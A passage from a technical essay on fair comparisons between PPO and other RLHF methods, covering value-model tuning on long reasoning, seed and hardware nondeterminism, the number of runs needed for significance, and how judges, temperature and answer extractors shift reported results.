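where $a$ and $b$ are the new probabilities of the first and second responses. The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time is therefore optimal for DPO, even though nobody has judged the third response. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out, because the SFT model gives the third response a probability of zero. Real language models give almost every response some small probability, so the penalty makes such a shift expensive instead of impossible.

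DPO's results on code may also reflect limited tuning. On CodeContest, ordinary DPO solved no problems and often wrote meaningless code. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO, but the paper lists only one learning rate. The zero score could mean that the training run failed, a doubt reviewers would also raise about a PPO baseline that scored zero in a paper proposing a new method.

### PPO on long reasoning problems

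Settings that work for short responses can fail on long ones. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve AIME problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer, not from human preferences. Standard PPO made the responses shorter and ended with a score of 5.6. With two changes to how the value model was trained, PPO reached 49.0.

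One cause of the collapse was starting the value model from the reward model, as Huang and colleagues did for TL;DR. Reward models tend to give unfinished responses low scores. Suppose the score is −4 near the start of a solution and rises steadily to 0 by the end. Because there is no reward until the last token, the advantage formula credits each rise in the predicted value to the latest token. Yuan and colleagues found that this false credit was largest for the earliest tokens, and they argue that it trained the model to write shorter responses.

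Value pretraining fixed this. Before PPO starts updating the policy, a fixed SFT model generates responses, and the value model learns to predict the rewards they receive.

The other cause was the parameter $\lambda$, which teams often set to 0.95. When the value model learns from a finished response, the final reward is multiplied by $\lambda^n$ before it reaches a token $n$ steps earlier. In a 48-token summary, about 9% of the reward reaches the first token. In a 1,000-token solution, the share is less than one part in a billion billion, so the outcome hardly affects the value model's early predictions. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model, which removes the decay, and allowed a lower value for the policy, where it reduces noise. Xu and colleagues had used 1 throughout their PPO training, so they avoided this problem on long programs.

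*VAPO* (2025) combines both changes with several others. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain PPO scored 5 on the 2024 AIME problems and VAPO scored 60.4. Removing one component at a time from the full method gave these results:

| Component removed | Approximate loss in points |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 49 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for policy and value model | 27 |
| $\lambda$ that adapts to response length | 15 |
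| Equal weight for every token in the loss | 7 |

The losses add up to 98 points, but the gap between plain PPO and VAPO is 55, so the components depend on one another. A team that adopts some of them can't expect a proportional share of the gain, and a search that changes one setting at a time could miss a combination that works.

*VAPO* compares its score of 60 with 47 for GRPO and 50 for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. GRPO would beat plain PPO, which scores 5, by 42 points and lose to VAPO by 13. VAPO trains a value model to guide the policy, as PPO does, and changing $\lambda$ is ordinary tuning, although readers may reasonably object that VAPO has too many additions to count as tuned PPO. A PPO score of 5 on this kind of task mainly shows that the value model failed.

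### PPO and GRPO under the same conditions

Those scores came from different training projects, so they can't show how much the value model contributes. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and varied how each calculated advantages. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs covered simulated control problems, maths problems, and long tasks in a computer terminal.

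They also varied how much PPO relied on its value model. With heavy reliance, the advantage of an early action depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. With light reliance, the actual outcome has about half the weight or more. A selection of their results shows how the winner depended on this setting and on batch size:

| Task | Heavy reliance | Medium reliance | Light reliance |
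|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated running), 25 steps | GRPO leads from batch size 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO leads at the largest size, 65,536 |
| Maths, 3B model | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks, 4B model | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

PPO generally led at smaller batch sizes. In the HalfCheetah task, changing one PPO setting turned a loss to GRPO into a win.

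Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely each method's average update points in the ideal direction. For a batch of $B$ responses, they approximate the expected agreement as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the agreement that the method would reach with an unlimited batch, and $\nu$ measures the noise in its updates. A value model reduces the noise, but its errors can also point the updates in a slightly wrong direction. As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$. PPO's agreement is then 0.50 at a batch size of 64 and 0.79 at 4,096, while GRPO's is 0.37 and 0.95. The two methods are equal at a batch size of about 433, so which one a comparison favours depends on the batch size it uses.

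In the language-model experiments on maths problems, Wei and colleagues pretrained PPO's value model and showed it the correct answer and a solution, which the policy couldn't see. Open-ended dialogue has no correct answer to show the value model, so a PPO baseline might do worse there. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with critic-free methods in five classic control tasks, using ten seeds for each configuration. PPO did better in every task except CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. There it often reached the maximum score and then collapsed. The researchers suspect that PPO made too many updates, and acknowledge that they may have underrepresented it because they did little tuning. GRPO had its own difficulties. In HalfCheetah it failed to learn when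 later rewards counted in full, and made progress only after de Oliveira and colleagues discounted them.

### Critic-free methods as the standard baseline

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF doesn't need PPO's complexity, since simpler methods such as RLOO did better in their experiments. One response to PPO's sensitivity is to use RLOO or GRPO as the standard baseline instead. Much of the field has already moved that way. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely gave up value models after DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong reasoning results with GRPO, citing lower memory use, simpler code and unreliable value estimates.

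The change would remove a large network from memory, and researchers would no longer have to decide how to initialise it, how fast to train it or how much to rely on it. Those decisions accounted for the difference between scores of 5.6 and 49.0 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. A team that needs only a baseline would have fewer ways to weaken it by accident.

A team using GRPO would still have to choose a learning rate, a batch size, a KL coefficient and the number of responses to compare for each prompt. Lian trained PPO, GRPO and DAPO on the same model and data, using an arithmetic game in which the player must reach a target number. Larger groups of responses made GRPO and DAPO more stable and more accurate, while raising the KL coefficient helped in some ranges and hurt in others. In de Oliveira and colleagues' control tasks, smaller groups worked better, so a group size that works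 in one setting is a poor default for another. The two findings can both be right, because the control-task groups mixed attempts from different starting situations, whereas a language model's group shares one prompt.

Lian also found that DAPO did best with dynamic sampling turned off. Dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's main features, keeps drawing responses until the group contains both correct and incorrect ones. Copying DAPO exactly as published could therefore have produced a weaker baseline in that experiment.

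GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which causes a further problem when the scores come from a learned reward model. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 0 and 1, and two responses to another score 0.50 and 0.51. GRPO gives both pairs advantages of −1 and +1, so a trivial difference, which may be noise in the reward model, gets as much weight in training as a large one. Wei and colleagues left out the division in their main control experiments for this reason. RLOO's updates reflect the size of the difference, but they also depend on the reward model's scale.

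A critic-free baseline may also be too easy to beat on tasks where a value model is most useful. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks, where each extra response takes the most compute. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) makes a stronger case for keeping the value model. It reports that using a frozen value model as the source of reward raised accuracy above that of PPO trained on correct answers. The experiments cover only maths problems and one family of 4-billion-parameter models.

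A method that beats RLOO doesn't necessarily beat PPO, because the ranking of the two depends on the task, the batch size and the quality of the value model. A well-tuned critic-free baseline is a reasonable choice for a paper that recommends its method over current practice, but a paper that claims an improvement over PPO in its title or abstract still needs a PPO model.

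## How much repeated runs of one recipe differ

Even with identical code and settings, two PPO runs can produce models with different scores. The difference comes partly from deliberate random choices, such as shuffling the data, and partly from rounding in hardware and software. If a new method's lead over PPO is no larger than the usual difference between two PPO runs, the lead may be due to chance.

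### What changes from run to run

The seed controls the deliberate randomness in a run, which includes the order of the training examples, the starting weights of any new layer (such as the reward model's output layer), and the random draws that pick each token from the policy's probabilities. Supervised runs with different seeds still train on the same examples, but PPO trains the policy on responses it generates, so one different token in an early response can change the reward, the next update and all later responses.

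The spread also depends on how many training stages the team repeats. If chance acts on each stage independently and the effects add up, the variance of the final score is

$$\sigma^2=\sigma^2_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}},$$

where RM stands for the reward model. Huang and colleagues trained all three models anew for each seed, so the spread among their policies includes all three terms. A team that runs PPO four times from one SFT model and one reward model measures only the last term. That is the relevant term when both methods start from the same two models.

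Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes varying outputs in text generation mainly to how the software splits up its additions. The split depends on how many requests the software is processing together, which changes with the load on the server. A common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results every time.

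The company asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels (GPU routines that add in the same order at any batch size), all 1,000 answers were identical.

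Training introduces another source of variation, because a widely used routine for calculating attention gradients, the backward pass of FlashAttention, adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

The number of GPUs can also change a model's output, because splitting its matrices across GPUs changes the order in which numbers are added. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, generated answers to AIME problems with Qwen3-8B under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, keeping the sampling seed fixed. All 12 combinations gave different answers. Batch-invariant kernels cut the average to 7.87 different answers per problem, and the team's own kernels, which add in the same order on any number of GPUs, cut it to one.

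Changing only the number of GPUs moved the model's AIME accuracy by more than 4%, which is little more than one problem on the 30-problem 2024 set. But it means that reusing the original seed on a different number of GPUs can still produce what amounts to a new random run.

### Generating and training with different software

Most reinforcement-learning systems use one program to generate responses and another to train on them, because the two jobs need different optimisations. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe how these programs can assign different probabilities to the same text even though they should match exactly. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update then becomes

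$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{train}}(y)\big],$$

where both policies have the same weights $\theta$ but run in different software. Correct training needs the same policy in both places.

Differences in arithmetic between the generating program and the training program can interfere with PPO's clipping. If the code takes the old probability from the generating program and the new one from the training program, their ratio can differ from 1 before any update. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) cites a run by the AI company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with matching arithmetic clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

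Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse when it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Training went smoothly when the company either made the two programs' probabilities identical or used importance weighting, which leaves the mismatch in place but multiplies each update by the ratio of the two probabilities.

The evidence is less consistent on whether removing the mismatch improves a run that would have been stable anyway. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a higher reward over 100 training steps with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues trained a model of the same size on GSM8K and got 60% accuracy with ordinary arithmetic, 68% with batch-invariant kernels and 73% when training and inference matched completely. Jiang found no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps with a 35-billion-parameter model.

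Zhang and colleagues report a large gap of 13 points, but they give only one score for each setting. Without repeated runs, readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to the arithmetic. Jiang's run was short, so it doesn't rule out a later benefit.

Numerical precision can matter even for an easy task. *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports a run that trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a reward for short answers. Any working algorithm should have learned this within a few steps, but the run did not converge at the default precision. A team rerunning PPO should therefore record the name, version and numerical precision of the generation software it used.

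### Exact repetition is now possible

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of the text-generation program SGLang, describes two separate GRPO runs that produced identical training curves. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar option for making whole PPO runs repeatable in verl, a reinforcement-learning library. Other systems make the generating and training programs agree, which is a separate goal because a mismatch between the two programs can be the same in every run.

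| System | What matches | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2025 | Two GRPO runs | Qwen3-8B | Generation takes 34% longer on average |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Two PPO runs | Qwen2.5-0.5B in the supplied test | Throughput falls 10–30%, or further with a reward model |
| vLLM, 2025 | Generation and training | Qwen3 1.7B | Training is 2.4 times slower |
| Jiang, 2026 | Generation and training | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Each training step takes 25% longer |

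Hu and colleagues' option slows training more when there is a reward model, which is a drawback for RLHF. The reward model has to score one response at a time, because the part of vLLM that runs it can't guarantee the same result at different batch sizes. The option also doesn't cover conversations in which the model uses external tools, because the tools take varying amounts of time and so change the order of later requests.

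SGLang's 2025 version didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or models split across more than two GPUs. Zhang and colleagues' kernels remove the two-GPU limit but make generation 22% to 63% slower.

The speed is improving. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports making generation 48 times faster and training nine times faster in a system where the two can match exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which generates text normally, checks it and redoes any part that fails the check. Only requests that must be repeatable need the extra computation.

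Exact repetition helps with debugging and with checking released code, but it doesn't show how lucky a run was.

Giving PPO and a new method the same seed doesn't remove luck either. They may sample the same responses at first, but after one update the two policies differ, and soon their responses do too.

### Measured variation between seeds

Reinforcement-learning researchers knew about this problem before RLHF became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running task and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so different that they looked like results from two different algorithms.

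In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times per game on a benchmark of Atari games for which papers usually reported only a few runs. They found that accounting for uncertainty could change conclusions based on average scores alone. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

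Recent measurements for language models range widely:

| Study | Training | Measure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B | Reinforcement learning on code | Problems solved | up to 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B | Reinforcement learning on code | Problems solved | about 0.7–1.0 |
| *REBEL*, 6.9B | Reinforcement learning on TL;DR | Win rate | 1.74 |
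| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 35B | Supervised fine-tuning | Accuracy in Greek | 4.4 |

The code results come from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), which used a variant of GRPO with three seeds per setting. All runs at each model size started from the same SFT model, so the figures exclude variation from the SFT stage. Other measurements from the same runs varied more. In one 32B setting, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the share of problems solved and 3.3 points for the share of wrong or crashing programs on hard problems.

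The largest figure comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions. These runs didn't use reinforcement learning, but variation from the SFT stage carries over into PPO.

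In the low run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, versus 10% and 3% in the other two. Its score on logic questions was also lower, at 35.6 versus 56.2 and 54.0. Much of the variation therefore came from one problem in that run. The length of the model's reasoning and the language it used hardly changed.

None of these figures is a direct measurement of PPO, and three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation. The same calculation gives an interval of about 0.3 to 3.1 points for Zheng and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.5. A team can't safely copy a standard deviation from another paper, and an estimate from three of its own runs is only rough.

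### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains $n$ models with each method, and both methods' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each method's average score has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ and standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

At the 5% significance level ($\alpha = 0.05$), the team reports a difference if it exceeds $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that large, the measured difference will fall below the threshold half the time.

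To detect a true difference $\Delta$ 80% of the time, $\Delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. This second number is $z_\beta$, where $\beta$ is the 20% chance of missing the difference. The requirement is therefore

$$\Delta=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

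The approximate number of runs per method is then:

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 points | 392 | 98 | 16 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with 90% power and found that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, which was more than their budget allowed.

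The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A team that estimates $\sigma$ from the same few runs should use a t-test, which has a higher threshold. With $\sigma = 1$, detecting a 2-point difference then takes five or six runs instead of four.

A team can reduce $\sigma$ by averaging over more tasks. Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on five datasets, averaging over 11 benchmarks each time, and the five gaps had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. If the gaps differed only by chance, $\sigma$ would be about 0.36 points for each model, since the difference between two models has twice the variance of one. With that $\sigma$, detecting their average gap of 0.7 points takes about four runs per method, and they had five, one on each dataset. PPO's small average lead is therefore more believable than a lead of the same size on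 one benchmark.

### The limit for one released checkpoint

A team that compares its method with a downloaded PPO model can train its own method as often as it likes, but it still has only one PPO run. The average of its own $n$ runs has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the single PPO score has a variance of $\sigma^2$. The variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\sigma^2=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

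More runs of the new method shrink the first term, but the second stays the same. The smallest difference between the two recipes that the team can detect 80% of the time is

$$\Delta_{\min}=2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}},$$

which never falls below $2.8\sigma$. That is 2.8 points if $\sigma$ is 1 and 14 points if it is 5. With $m$ released PPO runs, the expression under the square root becomes $1/m + 1/n$:

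| Runs of the new method | One PPO checkpoint | Four PPO checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0\sigma$ | $3.1\sigma$ |
| 4 | $3.1\sigma$ | $2.0\sigma$ |
| 10 | $2.9\sigma$ | $1.7\sigma$ |
| Unlimited | $2.8\sigma$ | $1.4\sigma$ |

Releasing four seeds at each model size, as Huang and colleagues did, is therefore very useful. A team with four runs of its own can detect a difference about a third smaller if it compares them with all four released runs instead of one.

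The team also cannot estimate PPO's $\sigma$ from a single checkpoint, so it has to assume that PPO varies as much as its own method or use a figure from elsewhere.

Releasing only the best of several runs makes the problem worse. If the developers trained four models and released the best one, its score will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean for their recipe. More runs of the new method can't remove this bias. Correcting for it requires knowing how many models the developers trained and how they chose among them.

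Variation between training runs doesn't matter when the claim is only that one finished model gives better responses than another, though noise from the test set still does. Researchers can show that their model beats OpenAI's released summariser by scoring both on enough posts. To show that their algorithm beats PPO, they also have to account for how much models trained with the same PPO recipe vary.

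### When some runs collapse

The formulas assume that scores cluster symmetrically around an average. Scores from RLHF runs don't always do that. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1B runs collapsed, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos say their low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation.

Suppose 90% of PPO runs score about 60, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% collapse and score 15. The average is 55.5 and the standard deviation is about 13.5. According to the formula, a team would need about 720 runs per method to detect a 2-point difference. But if the team trained only three models, the chance that none collapsed would be 73%. It would then estimate a standard deviation of about 1 and conclude that four runs per method were enough.

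In such cases, the team should report how often runs collapse separately from how well the healthy ones score. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the collapse rate. If four runs all succeed, the true rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. If two of four collapse, as happened to Huang and colleagues, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%.

The interquartile mean describes the typical run well, but it can hide occasional failures. If one run out of four collapses, it falls in the bottom quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean leaves out. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues also recommended plotting the whole distribution of scores, which would show the collapse.

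Collapses also affect comparisons with released checkpoints, because few teams would publish a ruined model. If a new method's average includes its failed runs and the downloaded PPO model comes from a successful run, the comparison favours PPO. If the team testing the new method leaves out its failed runs too, it compares the two methods only when they work, and readers don't learn which one fails more often.

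## How the scoring method changes the ranking

The scoring method can change which of two trained models wins. In Rafailov and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, GPT-4 compared summaries from a DPO model directly with summaries from a PPO model, under two sets of instructions. When the instructions asked only which summary better covered the most important points, PPO won, with GPT-4 preferring DPO's summaries 47% of the time. When they also asked for precision and conciseness, DPO won with 54%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

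Rafailov and colleagues used the second set of instructions for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 picked longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. They could check GPT-4's choices against human judgements, but a team without such judgements could have chosen either set in good faith.

### Temperature, ties and length

The sampling temperature can matter even more than the judge's instructions. In the same study, human judges preferred the PPO model's summaries sampled at a temperature of 1 over its summaries sampled at 0 only 17% of the time. A paper that sampled its PPO baseline at 1 and its own model at 0 could therefore report a large win even if its model were no better.

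Using one temperature for both models only partly solves the problem. DPO's win rate fell less than PPO's as the temperature rose, so a higher shared temperature favoured DPO. It is fairer to choose each model's temperature on validation prompts and then keep it fixed.

Teams also have to decide how to count ties. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue comparison, where GPT-4 called 28% of the pairs ties, PPO's win rate against DPO is 42% if ties count as losses, 56% if each counts as half a win, and 58% if the team drops them. A reader who compares the 42% with another paper's 56% might see a difference that comes only from how ties were counted.

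Response length can create a lead on its own. Suppose two models write equally good responses, but the judge prefers the longer one 60% of the time. If PPO's response is longer on 80% of prompts, its expected win rate is

$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56.$$

PPO's apparent 56% to 44% lead comes from response length. Splitting the prompts by which response is longer shows that PPO wins 60% of one group and 40% of the other. This check requires the individual responses and judgements, but papers often publish only the overall win rate.

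### Finding the answer in the response

Maths and multiple-choice tests can be scored without a judge's opinion, but a program called an answer extractor has to find the final answer in the model's text. Many models trained on maths use a formatting command to put that answer in a box. An extractor that checks only the box marks a correct answer as wrong if it appears anywhere else.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the effect by scoring the same saved outputs with several extractors. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning on maths answered 500 science questions. The trained model's lead depended on the extractor:

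| Where the extractor looks | Trained model's lead |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | 30.6 points |
| In the box or after a phrase such as "the answer is" | 9.8 |
| In the box, then for option letters in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The study compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning on three multiple-choice tests outside maths. In the comparisons where answer extractors copied from public code showed a clear gain, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a single extractor that read both models' stated answers, it was 4.0 points. Pooled over these comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from the change in answer format. A separate estimate, based on language models' readings of a sample of the responses, was 77%.

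The share was only about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter pair, because the starting model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to tests for which the extractors' developers don't use them, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in published scores.

### How much a few hundred prompts can show

Suppose a judge compares a new method with PPO on 300 prompts, with no ties, and prefers the new method on 162 of them. The win rate is 54%, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

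$$0.54\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times0.46}{300}}=0.54\pm0.056,$$

or 48.4% to 59.6%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with two equally good models. If the new method still won 54% of the time, the team would need about 600 prompts to put the lower limit above 50%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many prompts.

For *REBEL*'s largest model, tested on 600 posts, the same formula gives an interval of about 74.8% to 81.4%. This interval is much wider than the model's half-point lead over the copied PPO score.

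This interval accounts for the random choice of test prompts, but not for variation between training runs or any bias in the judge. If the judge favours long responses, using more prompts makes the estimated win rate more precise but doesn't remove that bias.

### Two audits of reasoning research

Two audits from 2025 show how much these choices affected research on mathematical reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, began with nine released models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They tested them on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, AMC 2023, which has 40, and MATH-500, which has 500. They kept the weights fixed and changed one part of the evaluation at a time:

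| What they changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Seed used to sample answers | Up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME |
| Evaluation software | No change for one model; 22.2% to 17.7% for another |

Models trained to follow instructions scored lower without their usual chat template, while some pretrained models may score higher without one. A low limit on response length also reduced scores because it cut off solutions before the answer.

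With 30 questions, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds and averaging the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. If a model always solves the same nine AIME questions and never solves the other 21, it scores 30% on every seed. Its score on 30 different questions of similar difficulty could easily be ten points higher or lower.

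They then scored a larger group of released models with the same software, choosing the best sampling settings for each. The reported gains for the three OpenRS models had been 10 to 15 points over their starting model on several tests. In the new evaluation, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, while the starting model scored 28.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%, keeping a clear lead over the same starting model.

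The ranking also depended on the benchmark. These three models all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |

Each of the three models came first on one test, so a paper that reported only one of these tests could have named any of them as the best. The AIME 2025 differences, however, are too small to support a ranking.

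In the audit, the starting model scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and all three models improved on that by at least 12 points after reinforcement learning. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher than all three, at 82.9%.

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning with official Qwen results or those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the score reported elsewhere. In several cases, the trained model also scored below the properly evaluated starting model.

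The essay attributes the low scores to fixable choices such as prompt format, answer extraction, temperature and length limits. It compared published scores and didn't rerun the training, although Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe it as an attempt to replicate the seven papers. It isn't fully independent of the first audit, because Prabhu worked on both and some of its replacement scores come from that audit.

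*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 with correct rewards (29.1 in a later version). Graphcore's review of the paper gives the starting score as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. Measured from the higher starting score, the gains shrink to 6.5 points for random rewards and 13.9 for correct rewards, so random rewards achieve about half as much as correct rewards instead of three-quarters.

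This correction may make the gains look too small because it combines a starting score from one evaluation with trained scores from another. A better prompt might also have raised the trained models' scores. A proper check requires scoring the models the same way before and after training.

### The replies and later evidence

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that their results hold across several prompts. They also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the question raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That score was higher than with any established prompt they tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues' audit.

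The finding supports both sides, because it shows that the original effect wasn't specific to one prompt and that changing the prompt can achieve nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Shao and colleagues kept the headline gain of 21.4 points when they revised the paper in February 2026.

Another of the seven papers tested the format explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, which raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%. Rewarding the model just for giving an answer that the program could read, whether right or wrong, raised the score to 65.4%, which is about 80% of that gain.

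However, the untrained model often failed to produce a correct answer at all under those settings, so extraction errors alone don't explain its low score. When Wang and colleagues had another language model look for correct answers anywhere in the responses, the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with the original program. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same model, so a different setup could improve its answers without training.

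MATH-500 questions may also have leaked into Qwen's training data, a possibility that *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) investigated. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems after seeing the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The benefit of random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

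Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. *Checking the Checkers* lists memorised questions, the effects of clipping and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method*, argue that the conclusions drawn from such experiments depend partly on how well the model already suits the task. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies another source of error, which arises when the trained model gets more compute than its baseline during testing.

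### What carries over to PPO and RLHF

Both audits cover reasoning tasks with answers that a program can check, and most of the models used GRPO or other methods instead of PPO, so the audits don't show that RLHF papers have underrated PPO. The size of the errors doesn't apply to RLHF either, because a summary has no boxed answer and RLHF tests usually have more than 30 prompts.

The few PPO results don't show a consistent bias. Wang and colleagues also used PPO to train one model on a single example and another on 1,209 examples, and the two scored 74.0% and 73.8% on MATH-500. Both runs started from the same model, which scored 36.0%. If that starting score is too low, it exaggerates the gain from PPO but doesn't change the ranking of the two trained models. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained with PPO, beat Qwen's instruction-tuned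 7B model on five of six tests. This is weak evidence about PPO itself because the two models had different training data.

Researchers still need to score the baseline as carefully as the new model. As with training settings, a team may choose the test prompt and temperature to suit its own method and never check whether they suit PPO. This problem occurs outside language models too. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers underreported how well the standard methods performed.

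### Why reward scores have no common scale

RLHF papers sometimes report a reward model's average score instead of a win rate. The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the reference summaries to zero, which corrects the overall average but not the shifts on individual prompts.

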